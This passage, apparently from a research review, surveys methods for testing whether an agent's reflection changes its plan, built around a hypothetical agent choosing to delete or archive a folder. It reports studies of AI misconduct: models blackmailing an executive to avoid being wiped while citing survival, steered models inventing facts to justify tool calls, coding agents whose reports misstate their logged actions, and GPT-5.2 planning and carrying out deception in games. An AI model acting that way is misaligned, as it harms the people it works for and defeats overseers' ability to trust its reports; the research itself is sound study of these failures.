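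Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, did include a plain retry. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions like those psychologists use to test reflective thinking. Each question had to have a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer, and it could not be copied from a published test. When a question failed, the model explained the failure and wrote itself advice as keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions. It then tried again with each form of advice and once with none.

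The average share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but most of the improvement seems to come from having another try. The plain retry did about as well as the keywords and the instructions. Only the explanation did better overall, and in six of the eight models its advantage was not statistically significant.

When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a match in 74.7% of cases, but the excess of about 11 points still suggests that models can describe a fault and then repeat it. In one case, o4-mini incorrectly argued that a well-known riddle was not part of the published tests, and submitted it. It made the same argument on its second attempt and submitted the riddle again.

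The software told the models which items had failed, so this did not test intrinsic self-correction. The models were never asked to revise valid items, so the experiment could not show whether they would have broken them. A more encouraging result from Chen, Wu and colleagues has the same two problems. When prompted to find the cause of the failure and change their strategy, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ fixed 43 of 62 wrong answers that they had earlier failed to fix. But asking for the cause of a failure reveals that the answer was wrong, and the experiment did not try the same prompt on right answers.

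The evidence from competition math is more favorable to reflection, which beat a short restart in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues. A test of the folder agent should apply both reflection and the restart to sound plans as well as flawed ones.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

Researchers can also plant an error, so that they know where it is, and see whether the model recovers without being prompted to. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models begin solving math problems. After 100 tokens, another model altered the text, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued as if it had written the error.

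| Model | Accuracy without the error | Accuracy with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Models with 7 to 27 billion parameters | 88% to 91% | 9% to 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 96% | 89% |

No one told the models to check anything, so these recoveries can't be compliance with a request. QwQ's accuracy fell to 24% when it had to continue an opening written by a different model. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's habit of checking depends on its usual writing style. A test that plants a flawed plan in the folder agent's transcript should therefore imitate the agent's style.

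Jia and Mu also distinguished between two ways a model can reach the right answer after a planted error. It may notice the error and correct it, or it may ignore the altered step and work out the answer some other way. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the school math problems, Gemma 2 9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases, explicitly corrected it in 1.6% and silently bypassed it in 94.5%. It followed the error in 40.9% of cases on a harder set of reasoning tasks, and in 64.5% when the error was a wrong number in a long arithmetic problem.

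Counts of explicit corrections depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Among the cases where the model didn't follow the error, the judge classified anywhere from 4% to 89% as silent bypasses under different instructions. Human annotators found that the judge had counted too many corrections under the original instructions. The annotators agreed with each other in every case on whether the model had followed the error, so that is the safer measure.

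On the same benchmark, Silver and colleagues found that small models rarely recovered from planted errors, whereas Jia and Mu found that Gemma 2 9B nearly always did. The difference may come from how they planted the errors. Silver and colleagues had a much larger model rewrite the opening of the solution, while Jia and Mu altered one step at various points and used only problems that the model had already solved correctly. Silver and colleagues also could not confirm that every commercial service continued the altered text as intended. A recovery rate therefore applies only to the kind of error tested, and an agent that notices a wrong number may still miss a wrong assumption about a backup.

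### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Stav and colleagues asked on which tasks reviewing an answer improves it. The five models they tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, are newer than most in this literature but older than the strongest models of late 2026. One task was to assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause in a logical formula was true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

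On this task, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. It corrected about three quarters of its wrong answers and made none of its right ones wrong. On a multiple-choice set of hard reasoning problems, its accuracy barely changed, from 35.0% to 34.5%, because it corrected 12.75% of all its answers during the review but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, which was more than a third of the answers it had originally gotten right.

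The same pattern appeared across 23 kinds of reasoning problem. Two other models rated how easy each kind was to check, and those rated easier to check tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match). Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16 points, while movie recommendations lost 4.

Stav and colleagues compared the revised answers with the first ones, rather than with a second attempt made without review. For the logical formulas, the review prompt also included instructions for checking each clause, which the first prompt lacked. The gain therefore reflects both the review and the better instructions. A developer could still use this result by giving an agent a checklist for reviewing its plans.

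Stav and colleagues included one task with no answer key, the word game Codenames. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others, and many clues may be reasonable. They scored each clue by the words the partner then picked. When models were asked to review their clues, the number of changes was a poor guide to whether they helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% and improved from 1.20 to 1.29, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview replaced only 38% and improved from 1.89 to 2.07.

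### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train models to revise their answers, and Zhang describes two methods. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for good results over several attempts at the same problem. S²R rewards both the final outcome and the steps of checking and correcting.

Evaluating this kind of training requires the four-way table from both before and after training. If the reward depends on improvement between attempts, training can raise the reward by making first attempts worse. A model that gets 60% of answers right on the first attempt and 80% after revision has gained no accuracy overall if it got 80% right on the first attempt before training.

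Kang and colleagues found that training on reflective reasoning may improve a model's first answer more than its ability to correct that answer. They made six versions of a set of solutions, cutting them off after the first through sixth appearance of an answer, and trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on these versions, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3.

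However, every training solution ended correctly and had reached the right answer more than six times. The solutions contained many examples of confirming a right answer and probably few of fixing a wrong one, so the experiment doesn't show that training can't teach correction.

The planted-error tests give some reason to think that training in reasoning can help models correct themselves. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, recovered far more often than the other models. In Jia and Mu's experiment, a small model trained on R1's output followed errors in 17% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 41% for Gemma and 66% for Llama. However, these models differ in many ways besides their training in reasoning, and the small R1 model's results come from a narrower selection of problems. Abandoning a harmful plan is also different from recovering from a wrong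 number, and it needs its own training and tests.

### Scoring plans without an answer key

Few planning tasks have a single right answer, but before running the test, an investigator can list the requirements a sound plan must meet. For the folder agent, the plan might have to free enough space, leave at least one copy of any file that nobody could recreate, stay within the agent's permissions and not interrupt running jobs. A plan is sound if it meets every requirement and flawed otherwise.

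Because several plans can be sound, the four-way table has to separate changed plans from unchanged ones.

| First plan | Same plan after reflection | Different sound plan | Different flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Kept | Harmless change | Broken |
| Flawed | Still flawed | Fixed | Changed but not fixed |

If an agent plans to delete a folder that has two verified copies, then decides to compress it instead, the change is harmless as long as compression frees enough space. Too many such changes would still be disruptive. The investigator should also record which requirement a flawed plan fails, to see whether the agent repeats the fault it has just described.

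Graders will disagree about some plans. Weatherhead and colleagues had three models apply their criteria and rejected an item if any model found a failure. The combined verdicts agreed only moderately with human graders (kappa = 0.54). Where possible, the investigator can instead test the plan by carrying it out on a disposable copy of the server and checking which files survive.

Planting the flaw removes much of the disagreement over whether a change is a correction, because the investigator knows what is wrong. It is better to do this by altering the situation and leaving the model's plan alone, as the paired directory listings do, than by writing a bad plan into the transcript. Writing in a bad plan is the most direct method, but models may give up a planted statement more readily than their own, as Gemma 3 did with city latitudes in the study by Kumaran and colleagues.

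The results then need adjusting for how often plans are flawed in normal use. The agent in the earlier example that found faults by itself changed 50% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones, beyond the re-ask rate. Suppose every change to a flawed plan fixes it and every change to a sound plan breaks it. In a test of 1,000 plans with half of them flawed, the agent fixes 250 and breaks 25. If only 5% are flawed, it fixes 25 and breaks about 48, so it breaks more plans than it fixes even though its discrimination is the same.

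Simply counting fixed and broken plans may be the wrong measure, because breaking a plan might waste an hour on an unnecessary archive, while fixing one might save a year of results. With these numbers, reflection is worthwhile if fixing a flawed plan matters at least twice as much as breaking a sound one. The investigator should choose this weight in advance, because it can determine whether the result counts as a success.

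Another option is to reflect only when a mistake seems likely, which is close to Bratman's view that an agent should not reconsider at every opportunity. In Zhang's study, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 80.8% to 72.3%. When a small classifier used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to choose which answers to review, accuracy rose to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't confirm that the classifier's training and test data were fully separate. After removing the effect of unreadable answers, Chen, Qu and Wang found only one task where reviewing low-confidence answers looked even marginally worthwhile. For the folder agent, a simpler rule would be to review any plan that destroys data, since it is easier to tell in advance how much harm a mistake would do than whether the plan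 contains one.

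## Testing whether the reflection caused the change

Suppose the folder agent has passed every check so far. It switches to archiving more often after a request to reflect than after a plain re-ask, it does so mainly when the listing shows no backup, and the archive plan is the better one. These results show that the request caused the change, but not whether the agent switched because of what it wrote about the only copies. It may have decided to archive as soon as it read the request and written the reason afterward.

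The developer's files survive whether or not the reflection caused the change of plan. But people who supervise agents read the reasoning to find out why a plan changed, and they learn little from a reason that did not contribute to the change.

### Four ways to test a reflection

In one run with a ten-sentence reflection, the model writes in the fourth sentence that the folder may hold the only copies of the results, and it gives the archive plan in the tenth.

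In *forced answering*, the investigator cuts the reflection after each sentence and adds the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "My plan for the folder is to". The model then assigns probabilities to "delete" and "archive" as the next word. The investigator takes one reading before the first sentence and one after each of the ten. Suppose the reason for archiving appears in the fourth sentence. If "archive" stays near 20% for three sentences and jumps to 90% after the fourth, the preference changed where the reason appeared. If "archive" was already at 90% before the first sentence, the reason came too late to have produced the preference. The *commitment point* is the place after which the preferred action no longer changes. The added phrase makes the model choose when it might have continued deliberating, so the readings describe what it would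 do if it had to stop there.

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and read the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They record the activations at one fixed place, such as the last token before the reflection, in a few hundred runs. They then label each run with the agent's final plan and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict that label from the activations. The usual score for a probe, AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen archive run above a randomly chosen delete run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the activations contain information about the plan, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations, which is called *steering*, and see whether the plan changes.

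*Resampling* can test the effect of a single sentence. The investigator cuts the transcript just after the fourth sentence and lets the model continue 100 times, then cuts it just before that sentence, lets the model continue again, and keeps the runs in which it writes something different in that place. If 80% of the runs with the sentence end in archiving, compared with 30% of the runs without it, the sentence made a large difference.

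*Transplantation* copies a passage of reasoning into a transcript that would normally lead to a different decision. For example, the investigator could copy the first nine sentences into the version of the folder case where the listing shows a complete backup. The agent is following the copied reasoning if it still archives, and relying on the listing if it goes back to deleting.

### Decisions that probes can read in advance

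The evidence that models decide first and reason afterwards comes largely from tool use. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool or reply without one. They trained probes to predict this choice from the activations just before the first token of reasoning. The best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. The scores dropped soon after the reasoning began and recovered by its end. The early prediction matched the late one in more than 80% of cases.

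Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple of the difference between the average activation before a tool call and the average before a reply without one. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. On one benchmark, the strongest settings made GLM-Z1-9B call a tool in 79% of the cases where it otherwise would not have. On the other, they stopped only 11% of its calls. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

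The reasoning often changed to suit the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song and that the available function was the volume control, so the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two language model judges agreed on the classification of 58 of Qwen's reversals toward a tool call on this benchmark. In 53 of them, the reasoning contained invented facts, values or user wishes. In the other 5, the model dismissed an obstacle it had acknowledged. When steering stopped a call, rationalization was less common, and most of the reversals came with long hedging.

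However, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the steering while the model wrote, so it does not show that the state before the reasoning fixed the action. The steering could have biased each sentence in turn, and the biased text could then have influenced the decision. One of their results fits this explanation. The strongest push toward a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen's decisions on the first benchmark when the model reasoned and 29% when it didn't. If the decision was fixed in advance and the reasoning had no effect on it, reasoning should not have made the model so much easier to steer.

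Forced answering gives similar results for tool choice without altering any activations. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied it after every sentence of reasoning in several open models. When Qwen3-4B had to select one tool from a list, its preferred tool stayed the same throughout its reasoning in 97.7% of 1,000 cases. On math problems with numerical answers, its preferred answer stayed the same throughout in only 19.4% of cases.

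Many of the changes Datta and colleagues recorded were brief. On the math problems, Qwen3-4B's preferred answer changed 7.15 times on average, but often went straight back. When they counted only answers that lasted for several sentences, the average fell to 1.64. Counting every brief switch between deletion and archiving as a change of plan would similarly overcount the folder agent's revisions.

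Models also keep expressing doubts after their answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how confident three open models were in their answers after each sentence of reasoning, and found the sentence that raised this confidence the most. Depending on the task, that sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b. The models often questioned and rechecked the answer after that, but this had almost no effect on its probability.

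To check this, Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math. Its final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the end of that sentence, and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the model had to answer straight after the altered early text and never reached the later passages where it might have caught the error. Any such measure also relies on hindsight, because if a late doubt had changed the answer, the settled stretch would have begun after that doubt. The finding is therefore that the last effective change tends to come early, not that a late doubt can't have an effect.

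### Decisions that form during the reasoning

On harder questions, a model's preference can develop at about the same pace as its written reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from part of their reasoning: a probe, forced answering, and another language model that read the text and reported whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, whose general-knowledge questions mostly need recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, long before the other model could tell from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together.

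Boppana and colleagues also looked for places where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization. They write in their summary that these passages appear almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in internal confidence, but their counts show a weaker pattern. On MMLU, the passages made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% of steps in the other responses.

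Some passages of reflection coincide with a change in the answer the model favors. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked about a line of Python 3 code, it first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Then the reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction and the answer in the text switched at about the same time. But Boppana and colleagues found no reliable pattern like this across the data. The internal shift tended to come before or after the reflection depending on the model, the questions and the size of the window they searched.

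The clearest evidence of a late decision comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), in which the model Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Staying silent is often right. A probe on the model's activations before the reasoning scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. The probe's score was still at about that level three quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, and a probe at the end of its prompt scored 0.997.

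The probe's last score for the reasoning model may reflect the model's own text, since by then it had often written down what it was about to do. The earlier scores, which stayed flat on short reconstructed conversations, are more informative. On complete conversations, however, the activations did contain a modest early signal beyond what the text showed.

Mendi and Bent then tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. These raw figures make the effect of the content look much larger than it was, because without usable reasoning this model tends to speak at nearly every opportunity, so any disruption pushes it toward speaking. The fair measure is the difference between the two conditions. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6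 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did.

### Six changes of direction per move

The study closest to the folder case, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tracks an agent's preferred action through its reasoning. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal in a small grid. At every step, it saw the whole map, reasoned, and chose one of four directions. The researchers used forced answering at 98,310 points in 1,276 decisions.

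The preferred direction changed an average of 6.0 times before it settled, and the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The probability of the direction the agent eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where the agent also explicitly announced its choice in the reasoning, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The sentence announcing the folder agent's change of plan is therefore not a reliable guide to when the plan changed.

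Few of these switches look like corrections of a factual mistake. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about its current situation, such as whether it held the key, before and after each of 682 changes of preference. An answer went from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only 14 cases. In 66 of 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, the model answered all six questions correctly both times. Six changes of preference per decision are evidence that the choice was still open, but they don't show that the model reconsidered it six times.

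Okcu and colleagues also paired the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different direction, then forced an answer. The model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the direction that the inserted reasoning had originally led to, and 13% to 17% to the one it had originally chosen for the map in the prompt. This held even when they inserted only the first tenth of the reasoning.

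That is strong evidence that the text influences the action, but the model had to answer at once, with no chance to notice that the reasoning described a different position. It could also have been repeating a direction mentioned in the text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) addresses this second problem in a model that navigates from images. The model's decisions changed when its reasoning was replaced with a fixed text, and also when it was replaced with reasoning that was plausible for the scene but reached a wrong conclusion. But a wrong conclusion still includes a direction the model could copy, so the second test doesn't entirely rule out repetition.

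Changing the grid agent's activations had much less effect. A probe on the activations from the last 12 tokens of reasoning could predict fairly well how firmly the model had decided. Yet steering those activations toward a chosen direction produced that direction in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random push of equal size did. Replacing all of them with activations from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that these activations control the decision.

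### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B almost never changed its choice of tool but usually changed its answer to a math problem, even though they used the same method for both. Tool choice often depends on a match between the request and the list of tools, which a model can find while reading the prompt. Long calculations, and map positions that the model has to work out from text, depend more on the reasoning.

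Scalena and colleagues found that the model family affected the commitment point more than the task did, with Gemma committing to an answer far earlier than gpt-oss-20b on the same problems. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest model's answers to general-knowledge questions were readable earlier than those of the smaller models, probably because it could recall more of them outright. Training also makes a difference, as it did between the two versions of Qwen3-8B in the conversation task.

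Researchers also define commitment differently. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines it as the first point where a forced answer is correct, even if later forced answers are wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) defines it as the point after which the answer stays correct, and finds that in arithmetic this comes near the end of the reasoning. The models in that study could often give the right answer straight from the prompt, but became less able to do so partway through their reasoning. Under the first definition, those cases would count as early commitment.

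*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model's answer would be right if the model stopped reasoning now from the chance that it will be right after more reasoning. A probe trained on final outcomes estimates the chance after more reasoning, so it may be predicting the result of that reasoning rather than detecting a decision the model has already made.

In the folder case, for example, suppose that after reflecting, the agent archives in 90% of runs when the listing shows no backup and in 10% when it shows one, and that half of the transcripts are of each kind. A probe that detects only whether the listing includes a backup would score 0.90 before the agent began reflecting, even if the agent made every decision by reasoning from the listing. The early scores for tool calls may have the same explanation, because an early probe can detect whether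 a suitable tool exists.

Branching from a single transcript removes this ambiguity. Suppose the agent archives in 60 of 100 branches and deletes in the other 40. All the branches start from the same state, as in the secret-number games, so a probe applied before the reflection can't predict which 60 will archive. The difference has to arise later, either in the reflection or in the final statement of the plan. A prior leaning could still explain the overall 60% rate. The remaining task is to find which sentences distinguish the runs that archive from the runs that delete.

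### Motives and plans in a blackmail scenario

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a resampling method to test this. They used a fictional scenario in which an agent called Alex learns from a company's email that it will be wiped within minutes and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences lead to the blackmail. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and regenerated the text from each sentence onward 100 times.

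Their basic measure compares the outcomes when a sentence *S* is present with the outcomes when the model writes something of a different meaning in its place:

importance(*S*) = D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σₐ *P*(*a*) ln[*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)].

Here *Q*(*a*) is the share of runs with outcome *a* with the sentence included, *P*(*a*) is the share without it, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. In the folder case, if the agent archives in 80% of runs with the remark about the only copies and in 30% without it, the importance is 0.58. If removing the remark lowers the share only from 80% to 77%, the importance is about 0.003.

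By this measure, every kind of sentence in the blackmail runs looked about equally important. But a model can drop an idea in one place and bring it up again two sentences later, so Macar and colleagues also measured a sentence's *resilience*, the number of rounds of regeneration before its idea stopped reappearing. They regenerated the text from the sentence onward and searched the new version for the closest match in meaning. If they found one, they cut the text there and regenerated again. They then recalculated importance using only runs in which nothing similar appeared from the original sentence's position to the end of the reasoning.

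The statements about survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of sentence. Removing them hardly affected the outcome, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003, and inserting more of them made little difference. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, were harder to remove, and removing them had much larger effects. In this scenario, the survival motive did not seem to produce the blackmail, even though a reader would find it the most striking motive in the text.

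That conclusion has limits, because Alex could still read in its email that it was about to be wiped, so removing a sentence about survival did not remove the reason to care about it. Macar and colleagues present the result as suggestive, because their method looks only at text and a motive could affect behavior without appearing in it. The result for planning sentences is partly built into the method. A run that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever caused the plan to be missing. In the folder case, "I will archive the folder" would also score high, although it states the decision without giving a reason, so the sentence to test is the one about the only copies.

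A sentence can also accompany an outcome without causing it. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. Runs containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had little effect because the earlier reasoning had already led to a rejection. A remark that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the share of acceptances by several percentage points on most of the résumés, presumably because it led the model to apply a lower bar than it would for hiring.

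Removing the remark about the only copies may also make no difference even if the remark did change the agent's plan, because without it the agent may reach the same plan for another reason, such as that it can't undo a deletion. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether a step was necessary and how far it moved the model from what one would have expected before that step. For example, a strong model may evaluate a logical expression correctly from any point in its reasoning, so that no step is necessary.

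### What goes wrong with a ready-made reflection

The simplest test would be to write a reflection and paste it into the agent's reasoning. Macar and colleagues compared this with using the model's own sentences. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested a pause or pointed to alternatives. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from other models or from other runs of the same model. For the rest, they had the model continue from the point of insertion many times and selected continuations with the intended meaning.

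The sentences the model had produced for that place had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Sentences from the other three sources changed the final outcome very little. Those the model wrote for another run did no better than those the researchers wrote, so matching the model's style is evidently not enough to produce the larger effects.

The immediate effects were more alike. In the blackmail scenario, the next few lines changed direction after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the model's own. Handwritten sentences were ignored more often (24.5% against 11.4%), but many did change the reasoning briefly before it apparently returned to its earlier course. For example, after the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this," one run kept discussing who held the keycard. The model's own "However, that's speculative" referred to the idea just before it,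 and the reasoning moved on to appealing to the board. The model's own sentences may have had more effect partly because they were more specific. Timing may also have contributed, because a model that is likely to generate a doubt at some point may already be close to changing course there.

A single inserted sentence had a much stronger effect in the grid experiment. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct direction. The model switched to it in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even where that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time. The two results are compatible because the grid sentence named the answer and the model had to act on it immediately, while the sentences in the blackmail scenario raised a general doubt and left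 the model free to reason its way back.

The results also depend on the subject. On math problems, the model ignored human-written sentences less often than its own (9.2% against 32.3%), and the human-written ones changed the next few lines more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections depend less on context in mathematics than in strategic decisions.

For the folder agent, a pasted reflection can therefore mislead investigators in either direction about how the agent's own reflections affect what it does. If the investigator inserts "Wait, these may be the only copies" and the agent still deletes the folder, the sentence may have had no effect because it didn't fit the preceding text. The same thought might have stopped the deletion if the agent had arrived at it on its own. If the investigator inserts "Archiving is the right plan" and immediately asks for the plan, the agent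 will probably repeat it, which shows only that it follows the text it is given.

It is better to let the agent write the reflections. The investigator branches the saved transcript a few hundred times with the same open question and selects runs in which the agent mentions the missing backup before it states a new plan. For each run, the investigator cuts the text just before the remark and regenerates it, keeping some continuations in which the agent makes the remark again and some in which the point never comes up. If the agent chooses to archive much more often in the continuations with the remark, the remark probably contributed to the change.

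This conclusion is only probable because the runs without the remark are a selected group, as with spontaneous reflection. The investigator can reduce this problem by also adding the remark to runs where the agent kept its plan to delete. To do this, the investigator finds places in those runs where the agent sometimes mentions the backup when regenerated, and inserts the remark it wrote there. As a control, the investigator gives another set of branches a sentence that the agent wrote at the same place about something irrelevant, such as the folder's name. The evidence that the remark caused the change is much stronger if removing it makes archiving rarer and adding it makes archiving more common.

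Transplantation can then show whether the request to reflect hinted at the answer. Macar and colleagues used it on questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They selected 40 problems on which the hint worked and, for each, a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had gradually biased the whole line of reasoning, and it also made the word "wait" 30% less common.

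A leading question could affect the folder agent in the same way. The developer might ask, "Would it be better to archive it?" and the agent might write a sensible reflection that never mentions the suggestion. The investigator can move that reflection into a transcript with the open question and let the agent finish. If it archives as often as it did after the leading question, the text of the reflection was enough to produce the effect. But the suggestion may still have shaped that text, so the investigator also needs to know how often the agent writes such a reflection after the open question alone. If it does so in 10% of runs after the open question and 70% after the leading one, the change is mostly due to the developer's hint.

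## Checking whether the revised intention governs action

Suppose the folder agent has reflected and written that it will archive the folder. It could still delete the folder, because it has yet to write the commands and its context still contains the old announcement and the listing that made deletion attractive. The *say-do gap* is the rate at which a model's action differs from what it said it would do.

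### What to record

For each run, the investigator needs the first plan, the reflection, the restated plan and the action. The first three are in the transcript, but the action has to come from the software's log of commands, because agents' summaries omit most of their actions. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared plans, logs and final reports from 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers, and found that the reports referred to about one logged action in eleven.

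Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this pattern may come from their measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. Even so, an agent that departed from its plan without saying so might still report the plan, and a developer who read only the report wouldn't notice.

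Sorting logged actions into broad types can hide whether the agent followed its revised plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used six types, such as reading files and running commands, and deleting a folder and archiving it would probably both count as running commands. Searching the log for a delete command wouldn't distinguish them either, because archiving frees space only if the agent removes the original after copying it. The investigator should check whether a complete copy existed on the other drive before the original was removed. If the agent started the copy but removed the original too early, it tried to follow its new plan and failed, which is a different problem from ignoring the plan.

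Fixed rules for reading the log are safer than a model's judgment. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts on 99 claims from the reports with a human coder's. The coder found that the log did not support 63 of the claims, but the model had accepted 37 of those 63.

### Private plans and public announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, kept a similar record for agents playing games. In each of ten rounds, five agents wrote private plans, announced their actions to one another and then chose what to do. The announcements were not binding. Agents announced in turn, so each saw the earlier announcements, and all of them saw the full set before acting. The experiment covered six games and three models (GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6), with 20 groups for each combination of model and game when all five agents ran the same model.

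The private plan can show whether an agent changed course after its announcement or never meant to follow it. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in two of the games.

| Announcement matches plan | Action matches announcement | Label | Diner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fully honest | 3.3% | 52.4% |
| No | Yes | Intended deceptive | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Yes | No | Impulsive deviation | 0.1% | 27.9% |
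| No | No | Premeditated deception | 96.6% | 1.3% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $5 more to whoever eats it and costs $6 more, but that diner pays only $1.20 of the extra cost. Each diner therefore gains $3.80 by ordering it, whatever the others do. But if everyone orders it, each ends up with $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 usually planned to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one, and then did so.

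In the conditions with the most broken commitments, over 90% of the breaks were already in the private plan, so these agents did not change their minds between announcing and acting. Comparing only the announcement with the action would have counted nearly every round as a change of intention.

The Volunteer's Dilemma comes closer to showing a late change of mind. A volunteer gets nothing, the others get $1 each if at least one person volunteers, and everyone loses $5 if nobody does. In 27.9% of cases, GPT-5.2 announced what it had planned and then did the opposite. However, most agents heard other announcements before acting, and any promise to volunteer made staying out more attractive. The last agent to announce heard nothing new, so its reversals would be better evidence of reconsideration. Even those would need a baseline for random variation, because Shi and colleagues ran the models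 above temperature zero.

Some agents labelled "intended deceptive" may have genuinely revised their intentions. The label covers agents that announced an action other than the one they had planned and then did what they announced. Some may have planned a lie and dropped it. Others may have changed their plan after hearing earlier announcements, told the group truthfully and followed through, as the folder agent should. The private plan can help separate these cases, because Shi and colleagues also asked each agent what it would say in public. An agent that had planned to announce its action truthfully but then announced a different one probably changed its plan.

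The setup also made hidden plans more likely to appear and to last. Agents had instructions to maximize their own payoff, and the planning prompt had separate questions about the action and the announcement, which suggested that the two could differ. Each agent also saw its private plan again before making its final choice. The 90% figure therefore shows that models can carry out a deception they have written down, if the plan faithfully records what they meant to do. It doesn't estimate how often a coding agent would mislead a developer.

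### Closing the gap by changing the announcement

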